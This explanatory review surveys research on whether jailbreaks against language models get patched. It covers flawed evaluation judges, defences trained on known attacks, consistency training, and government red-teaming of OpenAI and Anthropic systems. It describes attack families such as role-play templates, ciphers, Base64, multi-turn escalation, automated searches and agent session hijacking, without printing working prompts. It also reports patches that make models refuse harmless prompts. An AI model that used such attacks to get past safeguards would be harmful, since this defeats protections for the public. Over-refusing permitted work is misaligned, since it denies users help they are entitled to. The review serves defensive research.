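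A developer could therefore halve the success rate of old jailbreaks just by using different safety data. Different safety data could also explain the broad decline in jailbreak success that Huang and colleagues found on newer models, since one general improvement seems more likely than 11 separate patches.

### How a test can create or hide a decline

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to a small version of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, without using any jailbreak. With one answer per request, they counted no successes. They then sent each request 100 times, unchanged, and looked for at least one success per request. The result depended on the judge:

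| Judge | Requests counted as successes |
|---|---|
| Keyword check for stock refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3, a language model grading how specific and convincing the answer is | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | about 42% |

The keyword check did so badly because it accepts any answer without a refusal phrase, and some of those answers were incoherent. Even the 50% figure shows how easily a difference in testing can be mistaken for a patch. It came from the same model and requests as the 0% from single answers, but anyone who thought the two figures came from an older and a newer model would conclude that the developer had completely fixed the problem.

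The number of attempts also greatly affected the success rate of fixed templates. On Vicuna, another small open model, a science-fiction template succeeded on 32% of requests when the model answered each request once and 66% when it answered five times. If an old paper allowed five answers and a new test allows one, the success rate could fall by half even if the model hasn't changed.

Switching judges can have an even larger effect. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates the request into a less widely used language. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the keyword check and 2.7% according to Qwen3. They read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. There is no standard way to convert one judge's scores into another's, because the classifier counted more successes than Qwen3 for the translation attack but none for the science-fiction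 template, where Qwen3 found 37%.

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) measured the errors of several judges. A dedicated classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers but also flagged some harmless ones. Three general chat models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers.

Using the same judge on both models is necessary, but it isn't always enough. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge that does well on one model's answers can do much worse on another's, sometimes close to guessing, and that averaging several judges didn't solve the problem. Gao's experiments suggest one way this could happen. Adding a single refusal sentence in front of an otherwise unchanged harmful answer changed the chat models' verdicts 39% to 88% of the time. If a newer model often opens with a polite refusal and then helps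 anyway, such a judge's verdicts would show a large improvement in safety.

A test that allows many attempts can also hide a real patch. Suppose a developer cuts a template's success rate from 60% to 5% per attempt on every request. With 100 independent attempts per request, the template would succeed on practically every request before the change and more than 99% afterwards. A judge that makes occasional mistakes has a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and a tester allows 50 attempts, about 40% of requests will count as successes even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

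Nguyen and colleagues used three small models and 50 requests, ran the experiment once and did not validate their Qwen3 judge. Their results show that the evaluation choices they examined can matter enormously, but not how much those choices distort the results of a typical paper. The most informative retest would report success per attempt and have people label a sample of answers from both models.

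### Whether these explanations fit the GPT-3.5 drop

The 2023 drop on GPT-3.5 is a useful test case because Shen and colleagues measured it unusually consistently. They sent each snapshot the same prompts the same number of times and reported success per attempt, so the number of tries can't explain the fall. The judge might have handled the November snapshot's style differently, but that wouldn't explain why the snapshot refused to add 1 and 1 when the question was placed inside an old template.

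Chance differences between training runs are also far too small to explain why the average success of Shen and colleagues' 55 popular prompts fell by 58 percentage points between March and November. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a single model's average success over all the jailbreak prompts was typically about 3.4 percentage points away from the average for its data recipe.

If GPT-3.5 behaved like the small models, selection should have reduced the prompts' success rate by about 7%, but it fell by 85%. In March, 37 of the 55 prompts worked more than 80% of the time, and in November 39 of them worked less than 10% of the time, so at least 21 must have dropped from above 80% to below 10%. Chance alone should have produced hardly any drops that large.

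New safety data is a more serious rival explanation. It halved average jailbreak success in the small models, and OpenAI could have changed its data more drastically than Chang and colleagues did. GPT-3.5 kept answering plain questions at a steady rate, but that is limited evidence against this explanation. The model already refused nearly all plain questions about fraud, so stricter training on serious crimes could barely have changed the average.

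The model's refusal to do harmless arithmetic is stronger evidence of a change aimed at jailbreak templates, because a model that had only become more cautious about crime should still have answered. But the refusal can't show whether OpenAI trained on these exact prompts or on a broader set of similar ones.

Other declines are harder to interpret. The three old templates that Chu and colleagues tried also stopped working on newer Llama models, but the templates were weak to begin with, and Meta changed the data, the pretraining run and the safety training between generations.

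To separate these explanations, researchers could write a batch of templates, select the ones that work on the current model, then publish half and keep the rest private. Selection, chance and general safety training should weaken both halves about equally on the next model. If the published half's success rate fell much further, publication would be the likely cause. The result would be harder to interpret if the private templates resembled the published ones, since a good patch should block both.

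### What small models can say about large ones

Chang and colleagues' largest models have a billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. They repeated the comparison on one data recipe with models of 150 million and 300 million parameters, and at every size, a new pretraining run changed which jailbreaks worked. The correlation between runs was 0.784, 0.770 and 0.814, from the smallest size to the largest, and that trend isn't clear enough to extend to models hundreds of times bigger. The main obstacle to checking is computing time. The researchers cite an earlier project in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours of computing on a single high-end chip, and a comparison like theirs needs several runs.

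Commercial updates are also rarely as controlled as the experiment's comparisons. If two snapshots share a pretraining run, then judging by the small models, old prompts should behave almost identically unless the post-training data changed. A new generation usually changes the data, design and post-training at once, and it may have a guard model in front of it. The small models had no guard and no reinforcement learning, a later training stage that many developers use.

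The small models were also very easy to jailbreak. Fixed attacks succeeded on well under 1% of attempts against the Claude models that Franco tested in 2026, so a published prompt that works on such a model is much rarer. Its author may have tried thousands of prompts that failed before finding it, and it may depend more on quirks of that one model. If so, it could lose far more than 7% of its success on the next model, even without a patch. Nobody has yet trained a large model several times to test this.

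## Experiments in which a defence learns from known attacks

Researchers who build their own defences know exactly which jailbreaks went into the training data, so they can test how far the protection extends beyond them. Outsiders can't do this for GPT-3.5, because they don't know which examples, if any, OpenAI used to block old templates. In the researchers' experiments, a defence can learn to block most close variants of a jailbreak from very few examples, sometimes just one. It does much worse against other kinds of attack, and it often starts refusing harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

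### One example of each attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) suggested that developers stop looking for an unbreakable defence and get better at blocking new jailbreaks soon after they appear. At the time, people had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release.

The experiment covered six published types of attack, including role-play stories, requests written in cipher, and conversations that gradually work up to a forbidden topic. In the main test, the defender saw one successful example of each. A language model then summarised how the example worked and tried to write 1,000 similar prompts for other harmful requests. The researchers gave these prompts, along with harmless ones, to five defences:

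| Defence | How it uses the examples | Result on unseen variants |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Trains a guard model to label them unsafe | Best of the five, and only a little worse than on the original attack types |
| Text patterns | Blocks any prompt that matches a pattern found in an example | Much worse than on the original types |
| Embeddings | Converts prompts into lists of numbers and trains a simple classifier on them | Much worse than on the original types |
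| Examples in the guard's prompt | Shows the guard the five known jailbreaks most similar to each new prompt | Somewhat worse than on the original types |
| Added reminder | Appends a safety reminder that worked against a similar jailbreak | Sometimes better than on the original types |

Fine-tuning the guard cut the number of successful attacks by an average of 99.6% for new prompts of the same six types and 93.6% for variants the guard hadn't seen. The averages cover three models, GPT-4o and two small open ones, each behind Meta's Llama Guard 2.

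Text patterns were the second-best defence against the original attack types, cutting success more than 15-fold after one example of each. They lost more of their effectiveness on the variants because a pattern matches particular characters. For example, a pattern for "stay in character" misses "stay in charactr". One variant added misspellings and random characters, and another replaced the original ciphers with Morse code, which shares almost no text with them. A trained guard can use broader clues, such as whether most of a prompt is encoded.

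When the guard trained on copies of the single observed example, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over the original types and the variants. Training on 1,000 generated prompts for each type reduced the rate to about 1.3%, even though some of those prompts were poor. For example, the model wrote a coded prompt that only asked how to keep a network secure, when it should have asked how to break into one.

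The retrained guard blocked only slightly more harmless prompts than before. But the researchers measured this on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that had also supplied the guard's harmless training examples. They had filtered out inappropriate content too, which probably removed many of the borderline prompts a guard is most likely to block by mistake.

The 93.6% figure also depends on the choice of variants. Peng and colleagues designed the variants and used the same set against every defence, whereas a real attacker could keep changing a prompt until it got past the updated guard. Rewording made some old prompts work again on GPT-3.5 in much the same way.

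Later work has applied the same idea to deployed guards. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a small guard that went through six rounds of updates. Each update generates pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and concentrates on the ones the current guard gets wrong. Attackers can also exploit automatic updates. *Rapid Poison* (2026) shows that corrupted jailbreak examples can teach a guard to block harmless prompts.

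### A guard that retrains every week

Piet and colleagues studied how quickly a guard goes out of date. Their dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, arranged by date from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates on JailbreakChat. The researchers drew ten a day from these templates, favouring those that had many votes or were gaining votes quickly, to imitate users' choices.

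Most of the other jailbreaks come from Shen and colleagues' collection, which Piet and colleagues relabelled. Of 2,674 distinct prompts with a jailbreak label, Piet's team kept about 900. Many of the rest were one-off role-plays written to get explicit content, which nobody could reuse for another request. The team then paired each template that lacked a request with a different harmful request, so that a detector couldn't do well just by memorising the requests.

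A detector trained on only the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Its performance declined slowly, but a detector that handles a huge number of prompts can let many jailbreaks through even at a low miss rate.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week. Each week's version labelled the new prompts as harmful or harmless, and the next version trained on those labels as if they were correct. Over the whole test period, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 4% for the detector that was not retrained, when both were set to block 0.1% of harmless prompts. Retraining on correct human labels did no better.

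If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, a million prompts contain 1,000 jailbreaks and 999,000 harmless prompts. The retrained detector would catch about 997 of the jailbreaks and, because it blocks 0.1% of harmless prompts, wrongly block about 999 of those. About half of the prompts it blocked would be harmless.

A detector can also get worse when it is retrained on its own labels. When the researchers supplied only one week of human labels at the start, the retrained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks, while one they never retrained missed 2.0%. Both were set to block 1% of harmless prompts. With correct labels every week, the detector missed 0.2%. Retraining on its own labels probably made the detector worse because it mistook some new jailbreaks for harmless prompts and then learned from those mistakes.

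The most important limitation is that nobody was trying to get past this detector. The people who wrote these prompts in 2023 wanted to fool ChatGPT, and Piet and colleagues explicitly assumed that attackers either didn't know about the detector or didn't adapt to it. In a real product, people would abandon the templates that the detector blocked and look for ones that it missed. Jailbreaks might then change much faster than they did in this dataset, and the detector's own labels would be least reliable on the new templates, which matter most.

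The dataset also repeats each of the 76 JailbreakChat templates about 39 times on average, so once the detector had learned a template, it could score well on many later prompts. The 0.3% figure is therefore good evidence about people who copy popular jailbreaks from a website, but weaker evidence about people who write their own.

### Training the model to ignore the template

A developer can also train the main model to refuse known jailbreaks. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) use the model's own refusals as training data. They take harmful requests that the model refuses when asked plainly but complies with inside a jailbreak, and train it to respond to the jailbreak with its original refusal.

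The researchers started with harmful requests from HarmBench and put each one into several jailbreaks. They kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak version, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. They also tried training the model so that its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt, would be the same with and without the jailbreak text.

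A third version used refusals from an older model. Developers often reuse old training data, and the answers in it can go out of date along with the prompts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, the old answers came from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The columns below use two sets of harmful requests (ClearHarm and WildguardTest) and two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful (XSTest and WildJailbreak):

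| Training of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jailbreak success, ClearHarm | Jailbreak success, WildguardTest | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Its own answers | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| An older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Internal activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

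Training on the model's own answers stopped most jailbreaks, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, up from about 2%. Ordinary users would see a smaller effect, because these prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones. The two sets of harmless prompts are also small (86 and 105 prompts). Developers normally add harmless prompts that the model should answer to the training data, but Irpan and colleagues left these out to compare the methods in isolation.

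The old answers weren't clearly worse to train on than a model's own. With the old answers, Gemini resisted fewer jailbreaks but still answered more harmless prompts. The opposite happened with Gemma 3, a family of open Google models. The smaller Gemma model gave in to 3.9% of the ClearHarm jailbreaks after training on the old answers and 33.7% after training on its own, but the old answers also made it refuse more harmless prompts. All three models that the researchers tested this way scored slightly lower on a general-knowledge exam after training on the old answers.

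These old answers came from models only one generation back. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, the researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5. Gemini's score on the exam fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. A developer can probably reuse an old collection of jailbreak prompts but may need to replace the answers.

The test mixed jailbreaks that the models had seen in training with ones they hadn't, and the paper doesn't report separate results for the two groups. The drop from 67.8% to 2.9% therefore doesn't show how well the training works on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

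### Consistency training against an adaptive attacker

In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) tried to make consistency training work better on jailbreaks the model hadn't seen. In the older method, the model copies refusals the researchers recorded before training. In the new one, the model writes its own answer to the jailbreak at each step of training. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain harmful request, scores that answer.

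The scoring works one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, training tries to reduce the difference

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, $\tilde{x}$ is the jailbreak and $x$ is the plain request. The first term is the log of the probability that the model in training gives the token after the jailbreak, and the second is the log of the probability that the frozen copy gives it after the plain request. Suppose the model starts its answer with "Sure", to which it gave a probability of 50% and the frozen copy gave 0.5%. The difference is log 100, or about 4.6, so training makes "Sure" less likely. The model therefore gets feedback on its current mistakes instead of only seeing a fixed list of good answers.

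The researchers trained three open models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. Many of the training jailbreaks came from the collection Peng and colleagues had published, a small example of public jailbreaks being reused to train a later defence. Fixed jailbreaks succeeded 32% to 38% of the time before training, at most about 4% after the older method, and at most about 1% after the new one. The difference between the two methods was too small to be meaningful.

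An adaptive attacker separated them more clearly. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to attack each defended model. The attacker got up to 40 tries at each of 83 harmful requests that it hadn't trained on, in eight sessions of five, and one success was enough:

| Model | No defence | Older method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0% |
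| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0% | 0% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the older method. These detailed results average about 10%, but the abstract implies 13% and the main text gives 5%. In all three, the new method kept the attacker's success close to zero.

The older method's 0% on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, is misleading. After training with that method, the model's score on a set of maths problems fell from 90.6% to 6.8%, and its scores on science questions and following instructions also collapsed. The model may fail to give harmful help because it can no longer give much help of any kind. The older method doesn't always cause this collapse, since models that Irpan and colleagues trained with it still scored 66% to 85% on their general-knowledge exam.

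The new method did less damage to gpt-oss-20b, which still scored 88.4% on the maths problems. But Qwen3-8B's scores fell from 80.8% to 59.2% on the same problems and from 57.1% to 37.9% on the science questions. "Minimal capability degradation" fairly describes some of these results but not all.

This is a harder test than the one in *Rapid Response*, because the attacker could learn from each defended model's answers. However, all the training jailbreaks used role-play or fictional scenarios, and the attacker started from examples of the same kind. The results show that a model can learn to resist an attacker who keeps rewriting a familiar type of jailbreak, but not whether the same training would help against a different type, such as a request in cipher.

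### Harmless prompts next to a patched one

A general exam can miss much of the damage that a patch does. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) looked for this damage in models' responses to prompts that closely resemble the one the patch is meant to block. They ran 15,314 prompts from public jailbreak datasets on eight open models, then selected 50 cases per model in which the model had clearly given practical help with something harmful.

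For each failure, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with different punctuation, capitals or spelling. It also wrote ten harmless prompts, five that kept the original's structure but asked for something innocent and five that used its alarming words in an innocent question. A good patch should make the model refuse the original and its harmful variants while still answering the harmless prompts.

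The researchers tested four methods that push a model's internal activations towards refusal while it is running. None of them retrains the model, so the results are better evidence about the side effects of blocking a prompt than about what a model learns from seeing one. The table gives averages over the four small models in the main test:

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Change in general exam score |
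|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 30% | 98% | – |
| AlphaSteer | 80% | 90% | −7 points |
| AdaSteer | 85% | 83% | −6 points |
| AST | 90% | 52% | −16 points |
| CAST | 73% | 80% | −1 point |

AST, which pushes the model towards refusal on every prompt, blocked more harmful prompts on average than any other method, but it also refused nearly half of the harmless ones, and 72% of them on Gemma 3 4B. If the researchers had measured only how many harmful variants each method blocked, AST would have looked like the best patch.

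CAST, which applies the push only to prompts that seem to need it, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's exam score by only 0.07 percentage points, but it lowered the share of harmless neighbouring prompts the model answered by 26 points. A developer could therefore patch a jailbreak, confirm that the model still does well on standard tests, and not notice that it now refuses harmless questions about the same subject.

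The kind of mistake also varied. On Llama, AlphaSteer mostly refused harmless prompts that had the same structure as the harmful one, and rarely refused prompts for alarming words alone. Such errors would affect people who use a popular role-play format for innocent purposes.

Canesse and colleagues used a classifier to decide whether each answer was a refusal, and it agreed with people on 92.6% of a sample of 202. A more important limitation is that some of the "jailbreaks", including both examples shown in the paper, are just harmful questions that a model should have refused. Patching a long reusable template might have different side effects.

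### Attacks of a different kind

If new jailbreaks mostly recombine old tricks, training on a large enough collection of old ones should protect against future ones. The 2023 data give this idea some support. A detector that Piet and colleagues trained on only the first month of data still caught 94.5% of the last month's jailbreaks, while blocking about 0.1% of harmless prompts. People who copy and modify popular templates evidently leave much of the original intact. But the last month's prompts could include templates that were already popular in the first month, so the figure may overstate how well the detector handled new jailbreaks.

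Piet and colleagues tested the weekly retrained detector on prompts generated by two automated methods, AutoDAN and GCG, which had produced none of the prompts in the dataset. Among the generated prompts that drew a harmful answer, the detector caught 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG, compared with about 99.7% of the handwritten jailbreaks it was retrained to detect.

*AdaptiveGuard* found a similar weakness in Llama Guard, an existing guard model that hadn't been updated for the attacks in the test. Llama Guard caught 50% of prompts that used a role-play template, 20% of those that hid the request in code and 12% of those that encoded it in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

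These results look much worse than the 93.6% cut that Peng and colleagues measured on variants, but the two papers distinguish variants from new attacks differently. *Rapid Response* treated Morse code as a variant because the guard had seen an example of another cipher, whereas *AdaptiveGuard* treated Base64 as an unseen attack because the guard hadn't been prepared for it. Both are ways of encoding a request, so a guard that had learned from one might have done reasonably well on the other.

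A better test of recombination would train a guard on five of the six attack types and measure how often it blocks the sixth. The guards in *Rapid Response* were given at least one example of every type, so the experiment doesn't test this. The high scores on variants and the low scores on automated attacks are both compatible with recombination, which requires the old collection to contain the tricks that the new attack uses. Handwritten role-plays contain very little that resembles a string of characters found by a program.

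The same guard can look much stronger or weaker depending on which attack is used to test it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested one guard with two automated methods. A genetic search, which repeatedly mutates prompts, succeeded in 3% of attempts. A language model that writes attacks succeeded in 19%, even though it typically tried 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search. Only three of the 300 attempts got past the guard with both methods. A developer who trained and tested a guard using only the genetic search might greatly overestimate its protection.

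Looking for what a jailbreak does, whatever its wording, can reduce this problem. Piet and colleagues built a second system that runs when the main model gives an answer that seems harmful. It replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others, one at a time, and checks whether the remaining text also gets harmful answers to those. If the text gets at least five different kinds of harmful answer, the system flags it as a universal jailbreak. This caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts, several times as many as the weekly retrained detector.

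The second system wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, ten times the rate the researchers had set for the main detector. They therefore suggest using it to find new jailbreaks for people to review and add to the detector's training data. With something like *Rapid Response*, one confirmed example might be enough to block most close variants. But the system can't find a new jailbreak until the jailbreak has produced a harmful answer. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their approach. They consider the approach better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges than to cases where a single answer could cause serious harm.

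## What developers and government testers report about fixing jailbreaks

AI companies receive jailbreak reports from researchers, paid testers and governments, but they publish little about what they do with them. Much of the public record comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023. In 2025 it searched for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and in Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, the guard models that screen conversations with Claude. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) described finding attacks on both companies' systems, reporting them and helping to fix them. Davies gave no counts, but OpenAI has published some for its own products.

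### Seven attacks on ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated the product as capable of helping a novice create a biological threat, and added two safeguards outside the model. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether each answer is safe to show. A universal jailbreak has to get past both safeguards as well as the main model's training.

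In its system card for ChatGPT Agent, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and patching. The testers began with an older model, o3, and an earlier version of the safeguards, and the seven attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent too. OpenAI wrote that it had patched all seven and would give UK AISI the updated system for further testing.

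OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) covers a longer period and includes GPT-5. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI changed the product in response to some reports and corrected its policy enforcement after others. It also gave its classifiers extra training. OpenAI didn't say how many of the reports led to a fix.

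Some of the weaknesses came from certain product configurations, in which harmful text could enter or leave without triggering moderation, however it was worded. A better classifier wouldn't have fixed these. To improve its safeguards, OpenAI also tested them against the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found. Such testing shows a developer whether the reported attacks still work, but a good result is little evidence that new ones will fail.

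The system card gives one result of this kind. OpenAI tested the slower guard on a deliberately hard set of examples, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The guard caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about a third of what it flagged was acceptable. The set also included borderline biology questions, so the 84% isn't a success rate for the patches.

Each time OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, UK AISI attacked the new version, and it concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end of testing, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and it set off so many moderation flags that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

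OpenAI tested its banning process before release. For two days it ran its testers' conversations through the normal system, which flagged every active tester for human review, and staff then banned their accounts. A ban can therefore stop someone whose jailbreak still works. Bans are probably less effective against someone who copies a finished jailbreak from a forum, because that person skips the trial and error that sets off most of the flags.

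UK AISI's testers could read the slower guard's reasoning and OpenAI's internal policy, and OpenAI switched off account bans for them. An ordinary attacker wouldn't get this help and might have needed much more time to find the same attacks. But the testers were also a small team working for a few months, and a popular product faces many more people for much longer.

OpenAI also hired 16 testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. They submitted 179 sets of conversations, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. For each of these 16 sets, OpenAI either patched the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. It did not report how many fell into each group.

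A critic writing in *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* pointed out that it was unclear how hard it would be to find more weaknesses after OpenAI fixed the ones testers had found, because OpenAI published only the total and not the number found in each round. Finding four universal attacks in the first round and none in the last would suggest that few were left, while finding two in every round would suggest that plenty remained.

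OpenAI made the quickest fix on record within one business day, but it was for ordinary software flaws rather than a jailbreak. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with text that hijacked the agent, which let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. Such flaws can have a definite repair, whereas a jailbreak that exploits how a model responds to language usually has many variants.

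### How long a new jailbreak takes to find

UK AISI measures a system's resistance by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies called this a rough measure and gave three comparisons:

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, different kinds of harmful request | 10 minutes | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
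| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, testers broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack, but had to develop a new attack for the later one, which took seven hours. They presumably tried public attacks first, so the later system was probably resistant to the ones they knew. UK AISI didn't name the systems, which might come from different developers, so the comparison may not show one company improving.

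The other two rows show how easily a single test can mislead. Developers apply their strongest filters to a narrow set of requests, especially those about biological weapons. A company can truthfully report that those filters are strong while people on social media easily get the same model to produce other harmful content. Davies gave this as one reason outsiders find the state of jailbreaking hard to follow.

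Models also do not become much harder to jailbreak just by becoming more capable. UK AISI compared models' resistance to attacks from a public competition with their scores on a test of difficult science questions. Differences in score accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. UK AISI credits the improvement in resistance mostly to companies' work on safeguards, including finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks.

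By late 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and it kept finding them in 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a GPT-5.5 jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. The testers developed it in six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check whether the final setup worked because the deployed version had a configuration problem.

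In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported using more than 700,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI says it reproduces the attack, reduces the risk and tests again.

UK AISI nevertheless found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to a summary of the system card by the security vendor Penligent. OpenAI mitigated the specific attacks that UK AISI reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. This suggests that the fixes did not remove the underlying weakness.

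This is compatible with the model's good result in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, because experts who adapt their approach can find attacks that an automated tool misses. OpenAI had also already dealt with the attacks UK AISI reported.

These times don't show a steady improvement up to late 2026. The six hours for GPT-5.5 was for cybersecurity requests and the seven hours for the earlier system was for biological ones, so comparing them can't show whether safeguards got weaker. Davies also said that the team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, so safeguards could have improved even if the time stayed the same.

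### Updating a classifier after somebody breaks it

Constitutional classifiers learn from example conversations that a language model writes according to a "constitution", a set of rules about which content is allowed. When somebody finds a way past the classifiers, a developer can change the rules or add the new technique to the examples, then generate more training data and train a replacement. Creating and evaluating the replacement takes Anthropic a few hours. A developer can also replace the newer guard described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* separately from the main model.

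The quick part of a fix starts only after the company learns of the jailbreak. Under its procedure for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI learns of jailbreaks through social media, its own traffic and a bounty programme that pays outsiders to report them. Staff check that a reported attack works and that the guards missed it. They can then patch the guards, update the tests, or decide that the main model needs retraining.

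OpenAI's bounty for ChatGPT Agent pays for a much narrower kind of jailbreak than most of those on forums. Researchers must apply or be invited, and must use a single jailbreak strategy to get answers to a "ladder" of several biological questions. The 2025 call for applicants offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions. It also put prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement.

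Keeping a working prompt secret keeps it from other attackers while OpenAI fixes it, and should also keep it out of crawled training data. However, outsiders can't later test whether OpenAI fixed the attack or whether the same prompt works on another company's model.

The rules of a bounty also affect how hard the task is. In one of Anthropic's programmes, participants didn't know in advance what the right answers contained, but they could submit wrong answers without penalty, whereas a real attacker who acted on one might lose weeks. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, therefore consider this format somewhat easier than a realistic attack, which makes it a cautious way to estimate risk.

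### A proposal to patch every 24 hours

Clymer and colleagues, three of whom worked at UK AISI, describe how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse low. The developer collects jailbreaks that its output classifier catches, that people post online or that researchers submit for a bounty. It also buys them on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice to afford. It adds them to the training data of its classifiers and main model, and updates all of these every 24 hours. No company has reported running the whole procedure.

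The argument depends on how much time safeguards cost an attacker. Let $r$ be the number of harmful requests that get an answer, $Q$ the number per day that a novice could make use of, and $E(r)$ the extra time spent getting past safeguards. The chance of causing harm is then the same in these two cases:

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the chance of success after a given time without safeguards, and $p_{\text{post}}$ is the chance with them. A novice who needs 60 answers and can use three a day would take 20 days without safeguards. If finding jailbreaks adds 40 days, the novice needs 60 days for the same chance of success, and fewer people will persist that long. A published universal jailbreak that works immediately removes almost all of the extra time, and a patch restores at least some of it.

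Patch speed matters because the novice can use only a few answers a day. If the developer blocks a new jailbreak within 24 hours, the novice gets about three useful answers from it. If the jailbreak works for a month, the novice gets about 90, more than enough for the project in this example.

A system that is patched daily is difficult to test because a tester who finds a universal jailbreak could use it for every harmful request before the next patch. The hypothetical developer therefore patches after 24 hours or three successful requests, whichever comes first. Testers may use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks from the internet, so the results include the effect of published prompts.

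If jailbreaks are rare, a few lucky discoveries could dominate the result. Clymer and colleagues suggest that when one tester finds a jailbreak, the developer should edit it into many variants and give each to a different tester. With 20 variants, the developer gets 20 estimates, instead of one, of what an attacker could achieve from that starting point. The testers can keep rewriting their prompts, which makes this a harder test than the fixed variants in *Rapid Response*.

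Clymer and colleagues also simulated a universal jailbreak that made all the safeguards ineffective. With the example inputs they invented, the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level, so a developer with a one-month deadline would have time to improve the safeguards or restrict access. They warn that real estimates would be highly uncertain. Like *Rapid Response*, the approach doesn't suit harms that need only a few answers from the model.

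A developer could probably retrain a small classifier every day, but retraining the main model that often would be much harder. The plan also doesn't address jailbreaks that attackers keep private and the classifiers miss.

### A method that still worked after seven months

There are fewer reports of known jailbreaks that stayed unpatched, but some involve large developers. In the May 2025 paper *Dark LLMs*, Michael Fire and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University reported a universal jailbreak that worked on many of the models they tested, although its main idea had been online for more than seven months. They told the major developers about it and judged many of the responses inadequate. According to the Guardian, several companies didn't reply, and others said jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programmes.

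The idea behind the attack had been public for seven months, but that doesn't mean an identical prompt kept working for that long. The developers might have blocked the original wording and missed the newer version. The difference hardly matters to anyone worried about misuse, because an attacker who knows the idea can write a new prompt.

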